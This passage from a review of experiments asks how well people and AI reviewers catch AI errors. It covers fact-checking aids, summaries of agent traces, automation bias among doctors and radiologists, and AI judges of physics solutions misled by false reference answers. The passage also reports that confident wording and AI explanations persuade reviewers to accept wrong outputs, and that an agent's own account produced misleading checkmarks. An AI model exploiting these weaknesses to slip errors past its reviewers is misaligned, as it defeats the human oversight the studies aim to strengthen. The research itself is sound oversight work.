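| Search results only | 68.7 per cent | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3 per cent | 79.3 per cent | 64.0 per cent |
| Those, plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8 per cent | 86 per cent | About 45 per cent |
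| Debate | 64.9 per cent | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45 per cent is calculated from the other figures in its row. Showing raters everything except the confidence score helped them most when the AI checker was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. Showing selected quotations without the reasoning or verdict was the only form of help that clearly raised accuracy overall. It helped when the checker was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

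As in Si's experiment, the better kind of help depends on how often the AI is right. On the figures in the table, adding the reasoning and verdict to the quotations would help only if the checker were right more than about 74 per cent of the time, close to the 70 per cent from Si's figures. The models and tasks differed, so the match may be a coincidence. The 74 per cent threshold helps to explain why hiding the verdict worked here, since the routing rule had selected sentences on which the checker was right only 60.5 per cent of the time. On sentences where the checker was more confident, some of the fuller displays did better than quotations alone, but accepting the AI verdict did better still.

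The debate may have failed because it had twice as much text as any other display and because nobody had trained the model to argue both sides. Raters who saw the debate, or only search results, may have ignored what they were shown.

The task took longer with every kind of help, and longest with search results alone. In a later session with search results and quotations, people completed about 15 ratings an hour, or four minutes each. Five or six people rated each sentence, so each sentence took more than 20 minutes of paid time.

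In another test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80 per cent of their ratings right. Overall accuracy didn't clearly improve, and people who saw the reasoning and verdict were still misled when the AI checker was wrong.

### Why the benefit disappeared

The best overall result, 91.3 per cent, comes from that later session, in which 264 people saw the search results and quotations. On the 280 doubtful sentences, their majority vote was right 84.5 per cent of the time. In the first session, when people worked without help, the overall result was 89.3 per cent. But the later session was open to everyone who had taken part before, so the improvement of two percentage points combines the effects of the quotations and practice.

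A further round compared practised raters with and without help over the same period. Without help, they individually scored 82.7 per cent on the full set, up from 75.1 per cent in the first round. When the doubtful sentences went to these raters, overall accuracy was 90.3 per cent without help and 90.5 per cent with the quotations. It fell to 88.9 per cent when they saw the AI checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence.

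The likely reason is that practised raters no longer needed the quotations, probably because they had become better at finding evidence themselves. Working alone on the doubtful sentences, they scored 74.1 per cent, slightly more than the 73.3 per cent that less practised raters had reached with quotations. The AI checker could still mislead them, and its full output lowered their score on these sentences to 70.0 per cent.

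Jain and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of practice. Some raters had also worked on other teams' fact-checking tasks, and better raters may have been more likely to return. Some may also have remembered sentences they had seen before, since all the sentences came from the same set. Whatever the cause, a display that helps newcomers may not help people who use it every day. Professional reviewers, who start with far more practice, may respond differently from both groups.

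### Following an agent's steps

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of whether people can catch an AI agent's errors using its trace, which can run to many pages of actions and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company with some experience of agents. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent operates a web browser.

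In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and reviewed its work in the existing interface. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed the family didn't live in Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the system had asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

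The second study compared three ways to summarise a trace. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions. A "citation" summary explained the answer briefly, with links to screenshots. A "specification" listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made, for example, that a museum member wouldn't bring guests.

| Summary | Accuracy when the agent was wrong | Accuracy when the agent was right | Average time per task |
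|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39 per cent | 92 per cent | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52 per cent | 83 per cent | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65 per cent | 100 per cent | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary had its own three tasks, so differences between the tasks may explain some of these results. The participants' comments are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and one believed the answer because the agent's steps seemed logical. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still read the wrong price from a page, and a flowchart of the plan doesn't show that mistake.

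For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the specification. It linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the trace and the screenshots. Participants reviewed some tasks with this interface and others with a version of the existing one. They had about five minutes per task and could browse the web freely.

Accuracy was 77 per cent with the new interface and 73 per cent with the old one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The published figures imply that people missed 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the gain came entirely from two fewer false alarms. When people caught an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one, though this difference is also uncertain because there were so few participants. When they missed an error, their confidence was 4.8 on a seven-point scale with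 the new interface and 3.6 with the old one.

The interface may have caused some of that false confidence. The researchers wrote its annotations by hand, following the agent's own account of its actions, so if the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green tick. Many participants redid the task themselves in the browser, which may have narrowed the difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't go to that much trouble in everyday use.

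### Missing steps and confident wording

Natural errors vary so much that it is hard to tell which ones people overlook. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, used planted errors instead. They showed each of 800 online workers a picture, a description of a social situation and an AI system's judgement of whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, with step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning was either sound or contained one type of planted error. Participants said whether it contained a factual or logical error, then rated how much they agreed with the judgement and trusted the system.

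| Reasoning | Share of people who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5 per cent | 3.2 |
| Important step missing | 39.4 per cent | 2.9 |
| Contradiction | 69.0 per cent | 2.3 |
| Invented detail | 66.3 per cent | 2.2 |

Missing steps were by far the hardest to notice. Since 15.5 per cent of people reported an error in sound reasoning, some of the 39.4 per cent were probably guessing too. Park and colleagues also found that missing steps were the most common error in unaltered AI reasoning. The van brief's unstated charging assumption is a similar problem.

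The researchers also varied the wording from tentative ("might", "perhaps") to confident ("definitely", "without doubt"). Compared with neutral wording, confident wording lowered the odds of someone reporting an error by about two-fifths, but it had no clear effect on people's agreement or trust.

People who agreed with a judgement were less likely to report an error in the reasoning behind it. Agreement may have made them less critical, but noticing an error could equally have made them disagree. The experiment asked everyone directly whether there was an error. Reviewers at work may not ask themselves that question, so they could miss more errors. But people may do better with facts and figures than with the moral judgements in this experiment, which have no agreed answer to check against.

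### When extra material helps and when it persuades

These results seem to conflict. Explanations increased overreliance in the experiments by Si and Kim but not in Warren's, and quotations helped new raters while a better guide to an agent's trace didn't clearly help anyone. The results depend partly on whether the material gives reviewers something that could contradict the AI system. A quotation from the fleet survey might show that the saving on maintenance is 15 per cent, when the brief gives it as 25. An explanation from the AI system of why maintenance costs will fall by 25 per cent gives the reviewer nothing to compare with the claim.

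Hiding the verdict can help, especially in difficult cases. In the DeepMind experiment, people were clearly misled when they saw the verdict together with the reasoning or the confidence score. The harm from the verdict alone was too small to distinguish from chance. Warren's participants always saw the verdict, and explanations didn't measurably make matters worse, so showing the verdict doesn't always make an explanation misleading. The verdict can't always be hidden, because a fleet manager has to see the recommendation she is reviewing. But if a second AI system checks the brief for her, it could show her the survey page without telling her whether the brief is right.

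Keeping the source text in view also seems to matter. Kim's participants usually ignored links, whereas nearly all of Warren's opened documents that appeared in the same window. Warren's explanations also referred to the documents, and the task was explicitly about checking facts, which may have contributed to the difference. More text isn't always better, though. Jain and colleagues found that raw search results took the most time and didn't help, while selected quotations did. But the reviewer then depends on whoever chose the quotations, and Warren and colleagues warn that evidence chosen to support one side could be highly persuasive.

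The right amount of detail is harder to settle. A summary saves time but may leave out the step that went wrong, as the flowcharts did. A full trace includes that step but makes it hard to find among hundreds of others. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to solve this with a short list linked to the details, but people still missed just as many errors. Their list of assumptions is still promising because it shows reviewers assumptions they would otherwise have to think of themselves. Participants praised it and some used it to find errors, but nobody has yet tested it separately from the green ticks.

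## Experiments with domain experts as reviewers

Online workers may miss errors because they don't know the subject. A domain expert should do better, but still has to notice that something is wrong, locate the fault, and correct the work or refuse to approve it. A fleet engineer might feel that a 55 per cent saving is too high, fail to trace it to the survey and the bad sum, and sign the brief anyway because it is due that afternoon. Experiments with experts test different steps, so their catch rates don't all measure the same thing.

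### Noticing a wrong score

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured most directly whether reviewers notice an AI's errors. EduPanel is an AI judge that watches teaching videos and scores them from 1 to 5 on criteria such as factual accuracy, visual design and pacing. Twelve people with degrees and teaching experience scored 12 videos on ten criteria, first by themselves and then with access to the AI judge's scores and reasons. In the second round, they rated how far they agreed with each AI score and could change their own. The researchers had replaced some of the AI judge's scores with errors at least two points away from the original. They warned the participants that the AI judge could be wrong, but didn't tell them about the planted errors.

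If a clear "disagree" counts as a catch, the experts caught 44 per cent of the 26 planted errors. They also disagreed with 10 per cent of the AI scores that the researchers considered correct. They caught 29 per cent of the errors that were two points out and 41 per cent of those three points out. Even when an error was four points out, which turns the worst score on a five-point scale into the best or the reverse, they caught only 55 per cent.

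The reviewers were experts in teaching, and they didn't need to know physics or biology to catch the planted errors, because the researchers had removed any that required knowledge from outside the video. But one error that hadn't been planted did require knowledge of biology. A video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase. In the first round, all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, though one commented that they didn't know the subject well enough to judge. The AI judge flagged the mistake.

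The experts changed their own score in 21 per cent of cases when the AI score was a planted error, and in 17 per cent when it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad AI score without changing their own. But the experts had already scored the video independently, so those who recognised a bad AI score usually had good reason to keep their original score.

The direction of the changes matters more, but the article reports it ambiguously. It says that 17 per cent of "revised ratings" moved towards the planted error and away from the reference score. If this means 17 per cent of the roughly 66 scores that experts changed, the planted errors misled them in about 11 of 312 cases. But the article compares this figure with a share of all ratings. If the 17 per cent is also a share of all ratings, the number is about 53, which would be most of the changes.

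The agreement ratings don't show whether the experts located the fault, since someone could object to a wrong score for a bad reason.

### Where programmers lose an error

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the checks that everyone had to run in another two. In the last two it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke a written requirement. The researchers told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

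In one task, the code had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the silent defect was that it ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, nor would testing a cancelled charge, which the requirements also covered. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero.

The researchers had usable results for 71 attempts at tasks with a silent defect. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of them, or 39 per cent.

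| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 attempts) | Round 2 (35 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required checks | 92 per cent | 91 per cent |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 50 per cent | 63 per cent |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 42 per cent | 57 per cent |
| Recognised the defect | 31 per cent | 54 per cent |
| Fixed the defect, by any route | 28 per cent | 51 per cent |

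In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. Six of these 34 relied on the required checks alone, 23 did something generic, such as asking the agent to "check" its code, and five tested for a different problem. In another five failures, the participant misread evidence that was on the screen. In the remaining four, the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

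Nearly all participants did some extra checking, so a manager who asked "did you test it?" would have heard yes in most of the failed cases. Participants' confidence would have been no more help, because in 34 of the 43 failures (not necessarily the same 34 in which they did extra checking) they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on attempts where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't, though fixing a defect itself takes time.

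In the second round, participants checked no more often, but more of their checks led them to the defect. After allowing for differences between tasks, the improvement was clear for recognising and fixing defects and uncertain for the earlier stages. Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions performed. After failing one of the three, one participant suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. The improvement may therefore come partly from better testing and partly from a suspicion that people wouldn't have at work.

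A visible failure also seemed to make people more careful, though not for long. When a silent defect immediately followed a task where the checks had failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 attempts. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people did the tasks in the second order, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

### Doctors with faulty drafts and faulty advice

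Most of the programmers rated their own skills as intermediate, and some would not count as domain experts, but doctors who answer their patients' messages clearly would. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, primary-care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to such messages. The main figures come from the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty doctors each handled 18 messages, and four of the drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission. For each faulty draft, at least 13 doctors missed the error, and on average the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply that still contained an error.

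This simulation measured what the doctors sent, so its results combine all three steps. A doctor who felt uneasy about a draft but sent it unchanged counts the same as one who noticed nothing. The difference doesn't matter to the patient, but someone choosing a remedy would want to know which was more common.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* is a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 on automation bias in diagnosis, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation too readily. The 44 doctors, all registered in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as the usual reference material. One group saw the original recommendations, and the other saw a version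 in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six.

Three other doctors, who didn't know which group each participant was in, marked the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9 per cent with unaltered advice and 73.3 per cent with the planted errors, and the adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points. The participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 per cent with the errors.

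These averages cover all six cases, but the advice was faulty in only three. If both groups did equally well on the other three, faulty advice lowered doctors' scores by about 28 points per case. This may understate the effect on those who read the advice, because NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether doctors with partly faulty advice did worse than they would have alone.

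Errors were common in all these experiments, with errors in four of 18 drafts, three of six recommendations, and four of six pieces of code. They may be much rarer at work. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that people monitor automated systems poorly when the systems are highly reliable, so the doctors might catch a smaller share of errors in their own clinics. But they would know the patients there, and a mistake would have consequences.

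### More and less experienced reviewers on the same items

Neither medical experiment compared the doctors with lay reviewers. Dong and colleagues used non-experts, but on a separate set of videos and for a different purpose. The best available comparisons are between people with more and less experience of the same work.

The best-known of these is a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a category on a standard scale of how suspicious it looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI product but actually written by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

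With correct suggestions, the least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly and the most experienced 82.3 per cent. With wrong suggestions, these figures fell to 19.8 and 45.5 per cent. Experience therefore made almost no difference except when the suggestion was wrong, and an organisation that measured only its reviewers' overall accuracy could easily conclude that junior staff would do just as well. Even the most experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Some of the drop may be due to the mammograms themselves, because correct and wrong suggestions came with different ones.

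*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) avoids that problem. Nine readers looked at the same 20 brain scans twice, once with and once without AI markings. Some markings falsely indicated an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. The table shows how often readers rated these scans as unremarkable, along with results for mammograms and code.

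| What reviewers got right | Least experienced | Middle group | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms with a wrong suggestion | 19.8 per cent | 24.8 per cent | 45.5 per cent |
| Brain scans with a false AI marking | 23.3 per cent | 46.7 per cent | 63.3 per cent |
| The same brain scans without AI | 63.3 per cent | 60.0 per cent | 63.3 per cent |
| Silent defects fixed in code | 16.7 per cent | 39.1 per cent | 57.1 per cent |

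Without AI, the three groups of brain-scan readers were about equally good. The false markings often misled the least experienced readers but had no visible effect on the most experienced. This suggests that experience, besides building skill at reading scans, helps people keep to their own reading when a machine contradicts it. However, each percentage is based on only 30 readings.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) found an effect in the same direction when it compared 20 radiology residents at two levels of training on written breast-imaging cases. The odds of automation bias were about a tenth as high among those with more training, but with so few residents, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

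In all four experiments, the more experienced group resisted or found more errors. The researchers couldn't assign experience at random, so some of the difference may come from the kind of people who stay in a profession and become good at it. The relevant experience seems to be in the work itself, because the programmers who often used AI agents were no better at finding silent defects than those who rarely did.

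### Redoing the work instead of reviewing it

Experts can protect themselves from bad advice by redoing the task. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, found that experts also did this by habit. They ran workshops with 12 people from computer science and psychology who had experience marking student work. Each participant had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for two exercises with 41 answers each, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

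Most of the experts began by marking every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI system's. People in all four groups then found that this saved no effort and that they couldn't finish this way. One psychologist complained that you still had to read and assess everything, and then compare the marks as well. Another blamed the layout of the answers, which looked like exams they had marked before.

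After reflection, the groups proposed checking only some of the answers. All four would look at extreme cases, such as zero marks, full marks or an unusual answer, where they expected the AI system to be less reliable. One group wanted to check the answers of students whose marks from the AI system were too low to pass. All four also discussed how to make the task quick and enjoyable, for example by choosing the answers that were easiest to check.

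Each of these strategies leaves some errors unreviewed. An ordinary answer that deserved four marks out of ten and received six is neither extreme nor a fail, so nobody would look at it. Checking the easiest answers probably finds the fewest errors, since the AI system is likely to do well on those too. Faas and colleagues studied how to design better review software and didn't measure how many marking errors people caught, so there is no evidence on which strategy works best.

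The participants' feelings about errors also affected which ones they looked for. One computer scientist checked answers that had received full marks because that seemed most efficient, but felt bad about taking marks away from students. A colleague looked only for students who might have failed unfairly, reasoning that extra marks do no harm, and found the work more satisfying. If reviewers prefer to correct errors in one direction, such as marks that are too low, most of the remaining errors will be in the other direction.

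The groups then designed their own software. Two left out the button for accepting or rejecting each mark, because it encourages people to go through every answer. One separated finding errors from fixing them. Several wanted to see the AI system's confidence, and one participant would have started with the marks where it was lowest. This order, like the routing rule in the DeepMind experiment, would leave the AI system's confident errors unchecked.

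### Judging before seeing the AI system's view

An expert who commits to a judgement before seeing the AI system's answer can compare the two. The teaching experts worked in this order, and after they saw the AI judge's view, the average gap between their scores and the reference scores fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points on the 86 unaltered scores. However, the researcher who set the reference scores had read the AI judge's comments. When Dong and colleagues instead used references calculated from the experts' own first-round scores, the gap narrowed by only 0.05 to 0.10 points.

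Nobody scored the videos a second time without AI, so a second look alone might have helped just as much. No group saw the AI judge's view from the start, either. The experiment therefore didn't measure how judging first affects accuracy or the share of errors that experts catch. Judging first does have a clear drawback, because the expert has to do the whole assessment before the AI system can save any time.

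### Training and feedback on known errors

The 20 hours of AI training didn't prevent the doctors in the diagnosis trial from following faulty advice. The training may still have helped, but both groups had taken it, so the trial had no untrained doctors to compare them with. General lessons about AI errors also differ from practice on real examples with the answers revealed afterwards.

The second round of the coding experiment is closer to that kind of practice. Participants learned how their own first solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent. No group did a second round without this feedback, so its effect can't be separated from the effects of practice and any suspicion of a trap. After seeing the results, participants were still about as confident in the solutions they got wrong as they had been before.

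### Warnings about particular answers

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June 2026, reports a randomised trial of a remedy for automation bias. Seventy-two doctors with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. The design partly resembles that of the 2025 trial, but both groups received the faulty advice. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a rating and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation. Three AI models from different families produced the ratings.

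Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the loss that faulty advice caused in the 2025 trial, although the AI model was different and the figures are only roughly comparable. The doctors saw the traffic light and the general accuracy figure together, so the trial doesn't show which one helped. The traffic light seems more likely, because it showed them where to look, whereas a general accuracy figure applies equally to good and bad advice.

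The models that produce the warnings can catch a planted error because the experimenters, not a model, put it there. They may be less likely to flag a mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes. If they give such a mistake a green light, a doctor could be less careful than if there were no light.

### Showing the reasoning to experts

Written explanations often persuaded lay reviewers to accept wrong answers, but radiologists may use them better. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. Some worked alone, and others saw one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or one diagnosis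 with step-by-step reasoning.

Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation. The second difference is uncertain (confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2 points). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors.

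Part of the gain may simply reflect more accurate advice. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 15 when it gave a bare diagnosis. A group that always followed the advice would gain five percentage points from that one case, which is most of the 7.2-point gain. The ranked list, which gives a radiologist the most alternatives to consider, brought no clear improvement over working alone, but GPT-4's first choice on that list was right in only 13 cases. A cleaner test would show all groups the same diagnoses and vary only the explanation.

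### Checklists and second experts

None of these experiments tested a checklist of claims for experts to verify. The closest is the list of requirements and assumptions that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave to technology workers, who missed as many wrong answers with it as without it. A checklist might still have helped in the coding experiment, where 23 of the 43 failures involved only generic checks. But it would have had to name refunds as something to test, and working that out is the hardest part of the review.

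None of these experiments measured the effect of adding a second independent expert, but their results allow an estimate. If two teaching experts each caught 44 per cent of planted errors independently, together they would catch 69 per cent. They would also object to more of the correct scores, 19 per cent instead of 10, and someone would have to settle those disputes.

This estimate is probably too high, because some errors are hard for everyone. Participants fixed the silent defect in 75 per cent of attempts at the refund task, but in only 8 per cent of attempts at another task. If two programmers worked independently on each task, the chance that at least one would fix the defect would be 94 per cent for the first task and 15 per cent for the second, an average of 55 per cent. Calculating from the average success rate for the two tasks, about 42 per cent, would give 66 per cent instead.

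A second reviewer adds little on the harder task, and would add even less if both reviewers tended to run the same tests. Twelve teachers who reviewed the meiosis video found no more than a single teacher would have. A biologist would have been a more useful second reviewer than another teacher.

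## AI systems as reviewers of reasoning

Experts are often scarce. AI reviewers might fill some of the gap, since the AI judge of teaching videos flagged a biology mistake that all 12 teachers had accepted. The best evidence on whether they can is about checking reasoning steps. There is less evidence about checking sources and almost none about checking assumptions.

### Agreeing on what counts as an error

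To score an AI reviewer, researchers first need to know which solutions are faulty. The physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, led from Durham University, shows how hard this is to determine. Three AI models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) wrote the 237 solutions in numbered steps, and the researchers planted no errors. Annotators judged whether the final answer was right and, separately, identified the first step that contained a false statement. A missing proof didn't count as an error, although it did in the olympiad audit. A false statement counted even if the model corrected it later.

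In a pilot, six annotators scored 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed on the final answer 93.0 per cent of the time and on whether the solution contained an error 85.9 per cent of the time. They agreed on the exact step containing the error only 43.4 per cent of the time, or 64.3 per cent counting neighbouring steps as a match. The researchers also asked for the type of error and whether the solution was coherent, but dropped both questions because the answers were not very informative.

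For the main study, physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, two AI models debated all 237. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed a label, GPT-5.5 argued against it, and Claude gave a final verdict after further rounds. The lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. For the solutions that both had labelled, the physicists and the AI debate agreed on the final answer in 95.6 per cent of cases and on whether there was an error in 79.3 per cent. When both named a faulty step, they chose the same one about half the time.

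An AI reviewer's choice of a different step from the official one may therefore be reasonable. The labels probably also miss some errors. GPT-5.5 had written a third of the solutions it helped to label, and the researchers could see the reference answers when they set the standard, which can make it easier to overlook a subtle mistake in a solution that reaches the right answer.

### Eight reviewers without the answer

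The researchers first gave eight other AI setups, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, the question and the full solution but no reference answer.

| AI reviewer | Faulty solutions flagged | Sound solutions passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 97 per cent | 8 per cent | 0.525 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68 per cent | 38 per cent | 0.528 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 34 per cent | 74 per cent | 0.540 |
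| Llama 3.3 70B | 65 per cent | 54 per cent | 0.595 |
| Grok 4.3 | 43 per cent | 84 per cent | 0.632 |
| Kimi K3 | 39 per cent | 90 per cent | 0.644 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77 per cent | 82 per cent | 0.795 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73 per cent | 96 per cent | 0.844 |

Balanced accuracy averages the first two columns, so a reviewer that flags everything scores only 0.5. DeepSeek V4 Flash came close to flagging everything, and it would rank first if reviewers were scored only on the errors they caught.

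Suppose these rates held for 1,000 drafts, 100 of which contained an error. Fable 5 would flag 73 of the faulty drafts and about 35 sound ones, so an expert could read about 108 drafts instead of 1,000 but would never see the other 27 faulty ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash would miss only three faulty drafts, but the expert would have to read more than 900. The choice of reviewer matters a great deal, and the best one here is good enough to sort work for an expert, at least in physics.

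The reviewers were much worse at locating the fault. On average, they flagged a faulty solution and named the right step only 26 per cent of the time. This rose to 38 per cent on the 19 solutions where the physicists, the AI debate and the final label all agreed on the step, so disputed labels explain part of the low score. An expert who went straight to the flagged step would often start at the wrong step.

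Some organisations would like an AI reviewer to stop an agent before it finishes. The researchers tested this roughly by showing the reviewers one step at a time, without the steps that followed. Average balanced accuracy fell from 0.637 to 0.614, and the reviewers named the right step only 20 per cent of the time. Because they gave a separate verdict on each step, false alarms also accumulated in longer solutions.

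### What the reference answer adds

Average balanced accuracy rose to 0.712 when the reviewers were shown the reference answer as an unverified suggestion, and to 0.796 when the prompt said it was known to be correct. When the reference answer was labelled as correct, their recall (the share of faulty solutions flagged) rose from about 65 to about 95 per cent on solutions with a wrong final answer. On the 24 solutions that reached the right answer through a false step, recall fell from about 52 to about 44 per cent, which could be due to chance.

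Reaching the higher score requires little reasoning. A program that only compared final answers with the reference would score 0.888, well above the AI reviewers' average. With the reference answer, even Qwen3-32B flagged 96 per cent of the solutions with wrong answers, almost as many as Fable 5. Among solutions with right answers, where comparing answers doesn't help, average balanced accuracy rose only from 0.586 to 0.597.

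The result for hidden errors rests on only 24 solutions, and most of those errors did little damage. Eight were in a line of thought that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation mistakes that didn't affect the result. Only two solutions had no valid argument for their answer. One of these answered a question about which way a resonance frequency of a violin would move with a mute on the bridge. The model said "down" because the amplitude would fall. The frequency does go down, but because the mute adds mass.

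### Swapping the reference answer

Solutions with wrong answers may differ from the other 24 in ways besides the answer, so Yeadon and colleagues also ran an experiment that kept each solution the same and changed only the reference answer. They left out one of the eight reviewers, Kimi K3, because they couldn't turn off the randomness in its output.

They took 82 solutions with a wrong final answer and told the reviewers that this answer was known to be correct. In the depot example from the training experiments, this would mean telling a reviewer that the depot needs 330 kilowatt-hours, a figure that came from a multiplication error. The reviewers flagged a share of solutions 65.9 percentage points lower than when they were given the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they were given no reference answer, so giving a false answer did more harm than withholding the true one.

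The false reference answer even made reviewers miss errors they had already shown they could find. In 177 cases, a reviewer without the reference answer had identified the exact step containing the error. The reviewers passed 98 of these solutions when given the false answer, compared with only two when given the true one.

The researchers then did the reverse with 50 sound solutions, supplying a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. The share flagged rose by 58.0 percentage points. In 83 per cent of the newly flagged cases, the reviewer blamed a step in the middle of the solution, not just the conclusion. An expert who received such a report could waste a lot of time checking a specific objection to a sound step.

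Stronger reviewers were no less likely to be misled by a false reference answer. Fable 5 flagged 83 per cent of these faulty solutions without a reference answer, but only 19 per cent when given a false one that matched the solution's answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 84 to 27 per cent.

It is reasonable to believe a reference answer that is nearly always right, as the prompt said this one was. But reference answers can be false without anyone planting them, and the researchers found 16 such cases among these questions. In ordinary work, a client's expectation could have a similar effect. If the council told an AI reviewer that electric vans were definitely the right choice, the reviewer might go easier on the brief. Nobody has tested that, but in the physics study even an answer marked as unverified affected the verdicts.

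### Judge first, compare afterwards

These results support having the AI reviewer judge the reasoning before it sees the reference answer. Yeadon's team tried a version of this in which each reviewer gave a verdict without the answer, then saw it and could revise. This was the best design for finding the faulty step, at 42 per cent compared with 38 per cent when the reviewer had the answer from the start, but balanced accuracy was slightly lower, at 0.783.

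However, when reviewers could revise after seeing that the final answer was right, they withdrew some correct objections along with many false alarms. Part of this would have happened anyway, because models often change their judgments when asked to reconsider. Withdrawals were 41 percentage points higher on sound solutions and 19 points higher on solutions with a hidden error than when reviewers reconsidered without seeing the answer.

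An organisation could instead keep the first verdict, have software compare the answers, and send the work to an expert if either check fails. On the study's average figures, this rule would catch about 89 per cent of faulty solutions, compared with 84 per cent for reviewers that have the answer from the start. But it would also flag about 35 per cent of sound solutions, compared with 24 per cent for those reviewers. With the weaker reviewers, the extra false alarms probably outweigh the benefit of catching more faulty solutions. The rule suits Fable 5 better because it raised few false alarms without the answer.

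The same separation is useful when an organisation tests AI reviewers before choosing one. If the reviewers are given the reference answer, a single score combines how well they check reasoning with how well they compare two answers. Yeadon and colleagues recommend testing reviewers without the reference answer and scoring them separately on solutions with right answers, solutions with wrong answers, and naming the faulty step. Only the score without the answer is relevant to a task such as the van brief, which has no reference answer.

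### Judging sources

An AI reviewer may also need to decide whether a source is credible. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested this with six models and three made-up business and health questions. In each test, a model read a workplace chat in which four sources gave conflicting figures, then made its own estimate. The researchers varied how one source, an analyst, presented a figure.

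In one chat, an analyst put a company's customer retention at 49 per cent, while the other sources put it at about 82 per cent. The analyst's study covered 2,400 customers and reported a 95 per cent confidence interval of 48.97 to 49.03 per cent. With that many customers, the interval should run from about 47 to 51 per cent, so the reported one can't be right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval "suspicious" but still gave the analyst "significant weight" and estimated retention at 52 to 55 per cent.

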